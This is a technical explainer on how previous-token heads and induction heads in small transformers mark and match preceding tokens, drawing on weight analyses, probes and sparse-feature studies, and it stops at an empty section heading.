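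The toy induction head in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) works without separating the mark for a token from that token's own embedding, because the calculation includes only the path in which the keys come from the previous-token head's output. The tokens' own embeddings never compete with the marks, so the head can use the identity matrix for the whole comparison between tokens and still show a clean induction pattern on six random vectors repeated three times. Taylor counts ten terms in the output of a two-layer attention-only model and notes that the weight matrices have to suppress the unwanted ones. They can do so here only if the mark for A and the embedding of A point in different directions.

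### A random matrix remaps well enough

Training does not have to produce a special W_OV for this. Let x be a unit vector in d dimensions, and let W be a d×d matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d.

1. Each coordinate of Wx is a sum of random numbers weighted by the coordinates of x. Its variance is ‖x‖²/d = 1/d, so the d squared coordinates add up to about 1. The remapped vector is about as long as the original.
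2. The overlap between the two vectors is xᵀWx = Σ x_i W_ij x_j. Every term has mean zero, so the overlap does too.
3. Its variance is Σ x_i² x_j² / d = ‖x‖⁴/d = 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, the same as for two unrelated random vectors.

The last two steps also work if we replace x on the left with any other fixed unit vector, so the mark for A is nearly orthogonal to every token's embedding, including A's own.

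For this reason, Bietti and colleagues could leave the first layer's value and output matrices at their random starting values in their simplified model and never train them. The induction head has to learn to read whatever these matrices produce. For its key matrix, with the query matrix again fixed at the identity, they wrote down a sum over tokens:

W′_K = Σ e(k) (W_OV e(k))ᵀ

Each term connects a token with its own mark. A query containing e(A) selects the term for A, which gives a score of about 1 to any position that carries W_OV e(A). The embedding of A at an earlier position gets a score of only about 1/√d. When Bietti and colleagues trained this model on the trigger task alone, it reached nearly perfect accuracy, even though it had to fit 642 vectors (65 characters, 256 positions and a remapped copy of each) into 128 dimensions, where they could not all be orthogonal. The researchers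 did not work out how large d has to be in general and assumed that it is large enough.

The sum also simplifies. W_OV is the same in every term, so it can move outside:

W′_K = (Σ e(k) e(k)ᵀ) W_OVᵀ

If the token embeddings are orthonormal, the bracket is the identity on the space of tokens. The induction head then needs only the transpose of W_OV, which undoes the remapping. That one matrix works for every token, so, as with positions, a single rule can replace a long list of stored pairs.

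Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive the same matrix from the symmetries of the task and show experimentally that it works for tokens the model hasn't seen before. They kept drawing new embeddings for rare tokens during training, so their small model could not store a pair for each one. It still answered about 77% of test queries correctly in sequences made entirely of rare tokens.

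Training can determine which tokens the induction head responds to. In the 2023 experiment, an induction head trained with fixed triggers was active only for the triggers that occurred in training, while one trained with varying triggers was active for every repeated character. A previous-token head may therefore record the previous token at every position while the induction head uses only some of those records.

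### 64 dimensions for 50,000 tokens

Unlike the full-width heads of Bietti and colleagues, an ordinary head with d_head = 64 writes every mark into the same 64-dimensional subspace, so at most 64 tokens can have mutually orthogonal marks. The table of scores between all query tokens and all marks therefore has rank at most 64, while a perfect table, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, would have rank 50,000.

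The induction head can work with a far from perfect table, as long as the right mark scores clearly higher than the others. Suppose the marks are random vectors of length one. The table below shows roughly how much they overlap for different numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap of two marks | Closest rival among 2,047 other tokens | Closest rival among 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
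| 32 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

With random marks in 64 dimensions, the most similar wrong mark in the whole vocabulary typically scores about half as much as the right one. The induction head can compensate for these overlaps by matching a little more strongly. In a full context of 2,048 positions, it needs a match score of about 10.7 to give the right position 90% of the attention, compared with 9.8 if the marks were orthogonal.

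The number of tokens that a head can keep apart grows exponentially with its width. In 32 dimensions, about one random vector in 700 has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a given vector. The proportion falls to one in 90,000 in 64 dimensions and about one in a billion in 128. A vocabulary of 50,000 therefore needs roughly 64 dimensions to keep every other token's vector below that threshold for a given token.

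The limit is tighter for stored facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), which also treats weight matrices as memories for pairs of vectors, cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the number of facts that language models memorised grew nearly in proportion to their number of parameters. The weights have to hold each fact separately because a fact such as a person's birthplace follows from no general rule. The limit on the head is much looser because matching a token with its own mark does follow a rule.

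A head's narrowness has little effect on how well previous tokens are separated from current ones. If its 64-dimensional subspace is randomly oriented within the 768-dimensional stream, a current token's embedding overlaps a given mark by only about 0.04, while two marks overlap each other by about 0.13. With a narrow head, "preceded by A" is therefore easier to confuse with "preceded by D" than with "is A".

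All these figures assume random vectors. In a trained model, related tokens often have similar embeddings, so W_OV, which is linear, tends to give them similar marks. Bietti and colleagues show that the product of two narrow matrices can store the same associations as a full-width matrix, but again only if the head is wide enough for its vectors to be nearly orthogonal.

### Four subspaces and eight terms

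With one head in each of two layers, it is possible to list everything that the stream can contain. Muşat and colleagues did this in 2025 for an attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions. Writing W′_OV for the induction head's OV circuit, they found four subspaces:

| Contents | Source | Use in the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| e(z) and p | Embeddings | Supplies the query and the token to copy |
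| W_OV e(z) and W_OV p | Previous-token head | Supplies the keys |
| W′_OV e(z) and W′_OV p | Induction head, copying embeddings | Supplies the prediction |
| W′_OV W_OV e(z) and W′_OV W_OV p | Induction head, copying what the previous-token head wrote | None |

Each subspace has one direction for every token and one for every position, 64 in total. The stream would need 256 dimensions to keep the four subspaces fully separate, even with this tiny vocabulary.

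The last subspace exists because the induction head copies whatever its value matrix lets through. In A B C A, it attends from position 4 to position 2. There it finds e(B), but also the mark that made it attend there in the first place. If both heads attend perfectly and copy everything, the stream at position 4 after the second layer is

x_4 = e(A) + p_4 + W_OV (e(C) + p_3) + W′_OV (e(B) + p_2) + W′_OV W_OV (e(A) + p_1)

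Musat and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this sum. It has eight terms, four for tokens and four for positions, compared with four in total after the first layer alone. If both OV circuits copied without remapping, the token terms would add up to 2e(A) + e(B) + e(C), and the model would predict A instead of the right answer, B. Because each term instead lies in its own subspace, the output layer can read W′_OV e(B) and ignore the rest.

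The previous-token head also gives second-layer heads another input. A second-layer head can build its query from either the original embeddings or the previous-token head's output, and the same is true of its keys. In the 2026 analysis, each of these four combinations allows four elementary comparisons: the same token, an associated token, the same position, or the position one step back. The induction head needs only one of the 16, the comparison between the query's own token and the token that the previous-token head wrote at the key's position.

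### Concatenating instead of adding

Theorists often avoid overlap altogether by changing the architecture. In a "disentangled" stream, a layer appends its output to the stream as extra coordinates and leaves the existing ones alone. In the simplified model that Muşat and colleagues analysed in 2025, each position starts with a token vector and a position vector of D numbers each. The stream is 2D wide at first, 4D after the first layer and 8D after the second. The heads have no value or output matrices. After a perfect previous-token head, the vector at B's position in A B C A would simply be the list

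[e(B), p_2, e(A), p_1]

Here the previous token can keep its own embedding, because its place in the list shows where it came from.

In an ordinary stream, the previous-token head has to remap the token it copies so that the second layer can weight it separately from the current token. Under the proof's assumptions, which include starting all weights at zero, the second layer's attention depends on just twelve numbers. One is the weight for comparing the query's token with the key's own token, and another is the weight for comparing it with the token before the key. An induction head needs the first weight to be small and the second to be large. If the copy were unchanged, the two weights would have to be equal, because both comparisons would use the same directions.

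Muşat and colleagues describe the disentangled stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary stream in which all activations are almost orthogonal. This comparison leaves out some of the constraints on a real head. A concatenated stream has no cross-talk, whatever the vocabulary size, and the head copies its whole input without compressing it to 64 dimensions. It also always copies position, whereas a real W_OV can filter position out.

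The main drawback of separate subspaces is the width they require. With H heads per layer and L layers, an embedding can reach the end of the model by (1+H)^L routes, and each needs its own subspace. The 2026 experiment had one head in each of two layers, so it had four routes. With a base of 32 dimensions, these fit exactly in its stream of 4 × 32 = 128 dimensions. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 routes. In a stream of 768 dimensions, that leaves fewer than five dimensions for each, so routes have to share directions.

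The idealisation also assumes what the head writes. Musat and colleagues prove their theorem for fixed OV matrices that send their outputs into mutually orthogonal subspaces, which they call the main simplification of their analysis. They only sketch a possible extension to learned OV matrices. The theorem can explain how the other weights come to use a clean record of the previous token, but it can't show that training produces one.

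### A record for a later head's keys

The previous-token head's output affects the induction circuit only through the induction head's attention scores, so it doesn't have to look like a prediction of the next token. A common way to inspect a head is to multiply its output by the unembedding matrix, the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. With a random W_OV, as in the model of Bietti and colleagues, this would give almost nothing but noise of size 1/√d. Someone who relied on this test would conclude that the head does nothing, although the induction circuit could not work without it.

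It also helps if the mark has little overlap with the directions that the unembedding reads, because whatever the head writes remains in the stream until the end unless a later layer cancels it. If the mark for A resembled the output direction for some token, the model would give that token a higher score at every position just after an A. Training may still favour some overlap, because the previous token often helps to predict the next token.

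The circuit also leaves the exact form of the mark open. As Taylor points out, the previous-token head's OV circuit and the induction head's QK circuit only have to act like an identity matrix when multiplied together. Each of them can be something else on its own. If an invertible matrix R changes every mark from W_OV e(z) to R W_OV e(z), and the induction head applies R⁻¹ when it reads the marks, every matching score stays the same:

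e(q)ᵀ W′_Qᵀ W′_K R⁻¹ R W_OV e(z) = e(q)ᵀ W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_OV e(z)

Two models could therefore write completely different vectors for "preceded by A" and still complete patterns equally well.

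## What the weights of small trained models show

Researchers wrote the matrices described so far by hand or derived them in a proof. To find out whether training produces anything similar, they can inspect the weights of small trained models. The individual numbers in W_Q or W_K are of little use for this, because very different matrices can produce the same scores. Researchers therefore compute the scores by multiplying the QK circuit by position vectors or token embeddings on both sides, as in p_tᵀ M p_j, and put the results in a table.

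### A plot of every possible score

Muşat and colleagues did this in 2025 for an attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions. The model adds position vectors to its token embeddings. Its residual stream and heads are each 2,048 dimensions wide, far more than the 256 directions the circuit can use, so the vectors hardly interfere with each other.

Each training sequence lists eight items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. The items and labels are 16 different tokens, newly drawn for every sequence, so the model cannot memorise the pairs. Training took 300 steps with 512 sequences per step.

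The table for the first layer has 64 rows and 64 columns, one for each token and each position. Its four blocks are the four terms of the attention score. In the position-position block, the entries one step below the diagonal are the largest, as they should be in a previous-token head. The rest of the table is visibly noisy. Muşat and colleagues attribute some of the noise to the random starting weights and the randomness of training.

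The line of large entries is unbroken partly because Muşat and colleagues placed each training sequence at a random point among the 32 positions. The model needs to look one position back only from labels. If every sequence had started at position 1, labels would have occupied only the even positions, and training would have strengthened only every second entry. With random placement, a position in the middle holds a label in half of all sequences, while position 2 holds one in only 1 out of 16.

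In the second layer, the large entries form a diagonal in the block that compares the query's own token with the token the first head wrote. The model has no MLPs or layer normalisation, so these two tables and a third for the output matrix determine what it does on any sequence.

Muşat and colleagues also plotted the weights of their simplified model with a concatenated stream. They had proved that 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training, and by the end three of these were clearly larger than the others. One of the three makes each label attend to the item before it. In this model, each item gets a random position vector and its label gets a fixed transformation of that vector, so the first layer can learn this one transformation for all pairs.

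However, the transformation only maps labels back to items. At an item, an idealised version of this head finds no match and spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions. With eight pairs, its average attention to the previous token would be only about 0.6, even if it attended entirely to the previous token at every label. A head can therefore perform its full role in the circuit and still get a mediocre previous-token score.

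### Counting the pairs that a matrix has stored

A plot shows the pattern but doesn't measure it. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues introduced a measure called memory recall for their simplified two-layer model. Recall is the share of stored pairs for which the right partner gets the highest score. For the first layer, the pairs are neighbouring positions:

recall = share of positions s for which p_tᵀ W_K p_s is largest at t = s+1

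A random matrix would score about 1/256, or 0.4%, on sequences of 256 characters. The sum of neighbouring pairs that Bietti and colleagues wrote down would score 100% if the position vectors were orthogonal.

Bietti and colleagues plotted recall over the course of training. The first-layer matrix was harder to learn than the second-layer key matrix, and the model learned its first 64 positions much faster than the rest. In a plot of the trained first-layer matrix, the correct pairs stand out along the diagonal but become fainter towards the end of the sequence. Their explanation is that the head only has to mark the first occurrence of each trigger character, which usually comes early.

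The second-layer key matrix, which matches each character with its mark, is similarly uneven. Its entries are weaker for capital letters, which are rarer in the Shakespeare text used to make the data and so serve as triggers less often. The output matrix has an almost uniform diagonal, and the characters it has to produce were drawn with equal probability. A small model seems to store a pair more strongly the more often the pair is needed in training.

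High recall doesn't guarantee that the head attends mostly to the previous token. Recall counts a pair as correct even if it wins by a tiny margin. If the previous position scores 1.0 and 255 others score 0.9, softmax gives the previous position only 0.4% of the attention. The formula also fixes the earlier position and compares the later ones, whereas an attention head fixes the current position and compares the earlier ones. If one early position scored five points higher with every query, its recall would stay the same, but it would draw attention away from the previous token everywhere.

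### Learned distances and shifted blocks

The position part is easiest to read in a model that learns one number for each distance. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained such models on sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, where the probabilities for the next token depend on the last two. These probabilities differ between sequences, so a model has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

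They first wrote down a two-layer solution with a concatenated stream. One first-layer head has a large number at distance one, another has a large number at distance two, and neither takes any notice of the tokens themselves. After the first layer, each position holds a list of three tokens: its own, the previous one and the one before that. The second-layer matrix then has three rows and three columns of blocks, each 5 × 5. Only two blocks are nonzero, and both are multiples of the identity matrix:

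- The first, with strength β₁, compares the query's current token with the token just before the key's position.
- The second, with strength β₂, compares the token just before the query with the token two before the key's position.

A position where both comparisons succeed gets a score of β₁ + β₂. The previous-token head contributes to both, because its output provides the key in the first comparison and the query in the second. The basic induction circuit uses the head's output only for keys.

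When D'Angelo and colleagues trained all the weights of this architecture, the plots showed the same structure: first-layer heads that copy from one and two positions back, and the two shifted blocks in the second layer. β₁ was larger than β₂ on data where the most recent token was the better predictor of the next token.

They mention in an appendix that one of the trained models, the one without a BOS token on the simpler data, began with its first-layer heads already set to copy. Training could have changed these heads but didn't, which shows that the solution is stable but not that training would find it. They also trained a standard transformer with a 64-dimensional stream, an MLP, layer normalisation and learned embeddings. For this model they compared attention patterns instead of weight tables, and again one first-layer head attended one position back and another two back.

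### Splitting the matrices into pieces

Each of these readings began with a guess about which vectors to test. Parameter decomposition searches for the parts of a matrix automatically. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original matrix and as few as possible are needed on any given input. Switching the others partly or fully off must barely change the output.

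In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer and 128 tokens. The model adds position encodings to its embeddings. Its training sequences are random, except that a special marker token appears once at a random place and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first marker.

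The decomposition yielded one piece in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices. The query piece was active almost only at the token after the marker, and the value piece only at the marker. The key piece was always active at the marker and sometimes at unrelated positions. According to Christensen and Smith, the key piece aligns the vector at each position with the position encoding of the next. To check this, they left the position encoding out of the query at the token after the marker. That token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, even though the marker's key still contained its position.

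A single value piece can write only one direction, with varying strength, which is enough here because the head only has to signal that the marker came just before. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 pieces, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to predict. Christensen and Smith therefore recovered a simpler version of the usual previous-token head, which has to write a different vector for every token.

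The decomposed model reproduced the original's predictions almost perfectly, but not its first-layer attention. The average divergence between the original and decomposed attention patterns (zero if identical) was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The original head probably looks one position back throughout the sequence, while the task tests this at only one position, so the decomposition could switch the query piece off everywhere else without affecting the output.

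In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) have since decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model in which several heads share the previous-token behaviour.

### Reading a model trained on text

Unlike a collection of attention patterns, a table of weights covers every possible input, which is its main advantage. But the table becomes unmanageable for a model trained on text, because with 50,000 tokens, the token-token block for a single head has 2.5 billion entries. The table also gives common and rare inputs the same space, so it doesn't show which entries matter in practice. Layer normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the input, so the weights determine the scores only up to that factor.

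A mechanism can also be spread across several heads. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, but several second-layer heads shared the induction. They recommend experiments on the running model to find out which heads matter in such cases.

Elhage and colleagues needed a summary that would reduce each pair of heads to one number. They wanted to know how much each second-layer head in their two-layer model of 2021, which they had trained on ordinary text, reads from what each first-layer head writes. For keys, they defined the composition score as

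‖W′_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W′_QK is the second-layer head's QK circuit, W_OV is the first-layer head's OV circuit, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product of the two matrices is large if the first head writes in directions that the second head's keys read, and zero if those directions are at right angles. Similar ratios measure composition through queries and through values.

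Even unrelated heads overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shape. For heads with 64 dimensions in a stream of 768, random matrices score roughly 1/√768, or 0.036. If both heads use all their dimensions equally and one reads from exactly the subspace the other writes to, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125, which is only about three and a half times the random value.

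Elhage and colleagues first reported significant composition only through keys, and only between one previous-token head in the first layer and some second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. Most other pairs scored lower than random matrices would.

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit this way, but the score alone could not have shown what the circuit does. Dividing by the norms removes all information about how strong a head's output is. The score would also be just as high if the mark for token A matched a query for token B. They therefore multiplied the matrices out into a table of token-to-token scores to check that the second-layer heads matched tokens with themselves.

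### The second head that a bug had hidden

After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that their software had computed the wrong quantity. They had written a library to speed up calculations with narrow matrices, and it relied on a shortcut. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, and the library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where this isn't allowed. A small example shows why:

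A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0]

The product AB is zero, while BA equals A and has a norm of 1.

The composition score was meant to use the product W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_O W_V, but one of the versions the library computed used W′_K W_O W_V W′_Qᵀ. This product is large only if the first head's values and the second head's queries also read from the same directions. An induction head and its previous-token head meet this condition because the circuit compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to the induction circuit and filtered out other kinds of composition.

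The corrected plot still shows strong composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens instead of just the previous one. The description of one previous-token head feeding all the induction heads was therefore too simple even for the model it was based on. The original paper had already mentioned other two-layer models in which a head looked slightly further back, presumably so that induction heads could match more than one token.

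### One head with positions only and tokens only

Another way to separate the influences on a head is to run the model on incomplete inputs. In the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell did this with a public two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library, whose previous-token head is L0H3. Farrell fed in the position vectors alone, then the token embeddings alone, then both together. The tokens were random, and the attention scores below are averages for the token at position 8, with BOS at position 0.

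| Input | Attention scores | Attention after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Highest at position 7, then about equal at 6 and 8 | All on position 7 |
| Tokens only | The same everywhere except for a higher score at BOS | All on BOS |
| Both | Lower peaks at BOS and position 7 | Mainly BOS and position 7, with about 0.07 each on 6 and 8 |

The positions-only run fits a head whose position-position term peaks one step back. The tokens add a strong bias towards BOS, which competes with the previous token for attention when both inputs are present. Attention to BOS probably harms the circuit less than the attention pattern suggests. Elhage and colleagues noted that heads often use certain tokens as a resting place and that the value vectors there are small. Whatever L0H3 does copy from BOS is also roughly the same at every position, so it can't help the induction head tell positions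 apart.

Adding the tokens lowers the peak at position 7, probably because of layer normalisation. The tokens' average scores don't explain the drop, because apart from BOS they are the same everywhere, and a constant should not change the differences between positions. Layer normalisation scales every input to a standard length. Position vectors on their own are scaled up to that full length, but once the tokens are added, they make up only part of it. If the two parts were equally long and at right angles, the position part of each query and key would shrink by a factor of √2, and the position-position score would be halved. A positions-only run can therefore exaggerate how sharp a head is on real text.

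With positions only, L0H3 also failed to look back from position 1 to position 0. The failure disappeared from the average attention pattern when Farrell put the tokens back in, but the circuit still didn't work at those positions. When a sequence started with BOS, A, B and later repeated A, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When Farrell left out BOS, which put A at position 0, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower. In the idealised circuit, the induction head would still give B half of its attention without BOS.

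Farrell thinks the failed look-back may not be the cause. The problem could also lie in the value that L0H3 reads at position 0 or in how the induction head forms its queries and keys. Training probably always put BOS at position 0, so the model never had to copy an ordinary token from there.

### The look-back-two head

Another first-layer head in the same model, L0H0, attends mainly to the token two back. With positions only, it gives 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. The attention score for the token two back is therefore only about 0.75 higher than the score for the previous token. With tokens included, the pattern is even flatter and resembles a weighted average of roughly the last five tokens.

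In a second post, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell investigated what this head is for. Suppose the text contains A X B, later C X D, and then ends with A X. Both B and D carry the mark "preceded by X", so an induction head that used only this mark would have no basis for scoring B above D. The model still scored B higher, even when Farrell inserted more tokens between A and B. The table shows averages over 1,000 random sequences for each length. The last column is the difference between the raw output scores (logits) for B and D.

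| Length of the pattern from A to B | Probability of B | Probability of D | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The preference disappears at length six, where A is five tokens before the end and roughly at the limit of what L0H0 can reach.

Farrell suspected that L0H3 writes "preceded by A" at the final X, that L0H0 leaves a trace of the same A at B's position, and that the induction head compares the two. The second block of the matrix that D'Angelo and colleagues predicted makes the same comparison, with the previous-token head contributing to the query.

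To test the idea, Farrell changed the last A to C, which makes D the right answer, and then copied in the activations of one head at a time from the original run. For patterns of length three, both L0H3 and L0H0 clearly affected the answer. At lengths four and five, L0H0 had the largest effect of the first-layer heads and L0H3 mattered less, as one would expect if the token just before the last no longer distinguishes the two patterns.

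L0H0 seems to record which tokens came recently but not their order. Farrell built a sequence that contained A Y X B twice and C X Y D twice, then ended with Y A X. Before this ending, X had been followed twice by B and twice by Y, and the pair A X had never occurred. The model still favoured B over Y by 5.61 logits, apparently because A and Y had both come shortly before X when B followed. Farrell considers this suggestive but not conclusive.

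## How well the written token can be read from the residual stream

Farrell's experiments show that later heads use what L0H3 and L0H0 write, but not how accurately the previous token can be read from the residual stream after the first layer. That depends on what counts as reading it "cleanly", and researchers have tested at least four different criteria.

| Meaning | Test | What the test can miss |
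|---|---|---|
| A fixed readout recovers token t−1 | Take the dot product of x_t with W_OV e(c) for every token c, and pick the largest | Information in another form or from another head |
| A linear probe recovers it | Train a linear classifier to name token t−1 from x_t | Whether the model uses the information |
| A later head's keys depend on it and little else | Split the head's attention score into contributions from earlier components | Whether a contribution differs between positions |
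| A few directions hold all of it | Delete those directions, or everything except them, and measure the damage | What else those directions carry |

High probe accuracy is easy to over-interpret. In a one-layer model with a previous-token head, a probe could identify the previous token perfectly even though there would be no later head to use that information. On ordinary text, a probe can also predict some previous tokens from the current token's embedding alone. For example, the token before "York" is probably "New". Training the same probe on the embeddings, before any attention, shows how much of its accuracy comes from the current token alone.

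There appears to be no published figure for how often a fixed readout or a linear probe recovers the previous token in a two-layer attention-only language model. The closest measure is the memory recall of Bietti and colleagues, which tests each mark on its own, without the other vectors that share the stream. In a replication included in Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that in two-layer attention-only models the previous-token head's OV matrix moved token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the ordinary embeddings. This agrees with the idealised circuit, but Scherlis gave no accuracy for the readout.

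### A rough estimate

A calculation can at least show which quantities matter. Take a stream with 128 dimensions, and let the embeddings, the position vectors and their remapped copies all be random vectors of length one. The head gives 60% of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest thinly over many others. Leaving out that thin remainder, the stream is

x_t ≈ e(z_t) + p_t + 0.6 W_OV p_{t−1} + 0.6 W_OV e(z_{t−1})

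The fixed readout compares x_t with the mark of every candidate token:

1. The right candidate matches the last term and scores 0.6. This is the signal.
2. The other three terms have a combined squared length of 1 + 1 + 0.36, or about 2.4. Their overlap with any one candidate's mark is random, with a typical size of √(2.4/128), or about 0.14. This is the cross-talk.
3. A wrong candidate wins if its cross-talk is large enough. The largest of 64 such errors is typically about 2.3 times the usual size, or roughly 0.3. The largest of 50,000 is more than four times the usual size, or nearly 0.6.

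Cross-talk also moves the right candidate's score up or down by about 0.14. The readout would therefore be correct about 19 times out of 20 with a vocabulary of 65 characters, but only about half the time with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The estimate assumes that no other token gets much attention. If the remaining 40% all went to one other token, that token's mark would score 0.4 before any cross-talk.

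### What training can change

Training can improve on these numbers in several ways. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its scores also include the overlap between the right mark and the wrong ones, which raises the highest wrong score in the original case to 0.62.

| Change | Score of the right token | Best wrong score among 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.62 |
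| 99% of the attention on the previous token | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Head writes twice as strongly | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 768 dimensions instead of 128 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Marks in 64 dimensions of their own | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the embeddings and positions cause no cross-talk, and the marks interfere only with each other. More attention to the previous token would then raise the right and wrong scores by the same proportion.

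A trained probe or key matrix can also compensate for a poor record of the previous token. With 65 characters, the current token's embedding always lies in a space of at most 65 dimensions. The probe or key matrix can ignore that space and read only the other 63 dimensions, though this loses about half of the mark's squared length.

The induction head also has an easier task than someone trying to name the previous token from the residual stream. In a sequence of 256 characters, it compares at most 255 positions, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The right position scores about 0.6, and the best wrong one about 0.4. A model could therefore complete patterns fairly well even if nobody could reliably name every previous token from its stream.

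### Probes for the previous token

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes for the previous token and other nearby tokens in two much larger models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead, on 428,000 tokens of varied text. Both models have 32 layers, and their vocabularies contain 32,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively.

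They then tested the probes on prompts about facts the model knew. When the subject of the prompt was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly 100% of the time, even excluding cases where that token was BOS. So probes can read the previous token almost perfectly in a model with a large vocabulary.

At the last token of a multi-token name or word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the previous token and the current one dropped sharply in the early layers. On ordinary text, it fell more gradually. Feucht and colleagues call the sharp drop erasure, and they suspect that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

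Each layer had its own probe, so a change in the mark's direction would not explain the drop. Later layers must have cancelled the mark or added enough other material to hide it from a linear classifier. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. Sequences from names and from other text had appeared in the training data at similar rates, and the erasure remained after they removed the few common sequences.

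These probes measure what a classifier can recover, and Feucht and colleagues did not test whether any attention head uses that information. The results also don't carry over directly to a two-layer attention-only model, because there the induction head reads the stream right after the previous-token head writes to it, with no layer in between that could erase anything.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance to look for the previous token, as they do with a probe. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active to find out what it represents.

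Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model with MLPs. On average, 12 features were active at a time. Replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 87% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

One feature became active when induction predicted "board" as the next token, as at the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard". Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidates for features of this kind, each for a different token. Of these, 450 also behaved as expected on text, compared with 3 of 500 features in a control group. Such features represent the prediction that the induction head writes after it finds a match. They are only indirect evidence about the mark "preceded by black", which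 a first-layer head must supply before the induction head can find that match.

When the "board" feature's activation was above 5, "board" tokens earlier in the text explained over 99.9% of its variation, but at low activations it also responded to other things. Kissane and colleagues give two likely reasons. Features that are not orthogonal interfere with each other, and a dictionary of about 16,000 features is too small to have one feature per token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Both reasons would also apply to marks for the previous token.

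*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (April 2025) replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer with sparse parts and traces induction through them as a graph of features. The graph shows which features feed into which others, but it doesn't give an error rate for reading the previous token.

### Features for "last token was Aunt"

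More direct examples of shifted token information come from Anthropic's work on its own models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the stream at an earlier position is a sum of features g_k with strengths b_k, the attention score between them becomes

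s = Σ a_i b_k f_iᵀ M g_k

plus bias terms and terms for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each product of two features makes its own contribution, and researchers can list the largest ones.

Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They found a feature for "last token was Aunt" at the first "Sally". In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", a feature for "Mary" at the end of the text interacted with a feature for "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", which is the same match as in the idealised circuit.

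The features also show how much a large model adds to that circuit. The heads that copied "Aunt" into the position of "Sally" attended from a first name to a title. They may also have used positional information, which Kamath and colleagues left out of their analysis. The later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This confirms that the heads use information about the preceding word, but in a more general form than its exact token.

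A mark can also be spread over several heads. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compared two ways of describing an attention layer in an 18-layer model. To reach the same accuracy, features that could draw on only one head needed to be active two to four times as often as features that could combine heads. A readout through a single head's W_OV may therefore find only part of what a layer records about the previous token.

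A list of feature interactions explains a single attention score and doesn't always give a general rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that connects the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776". From the interactions, the head seemed to work for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested them all, it attended strongly only up to 1986. A few clean examples of "token after X" are similarly weak evidence that a model has an equally good mark for all 50,000 tokens.

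### Scores split by first-layer head

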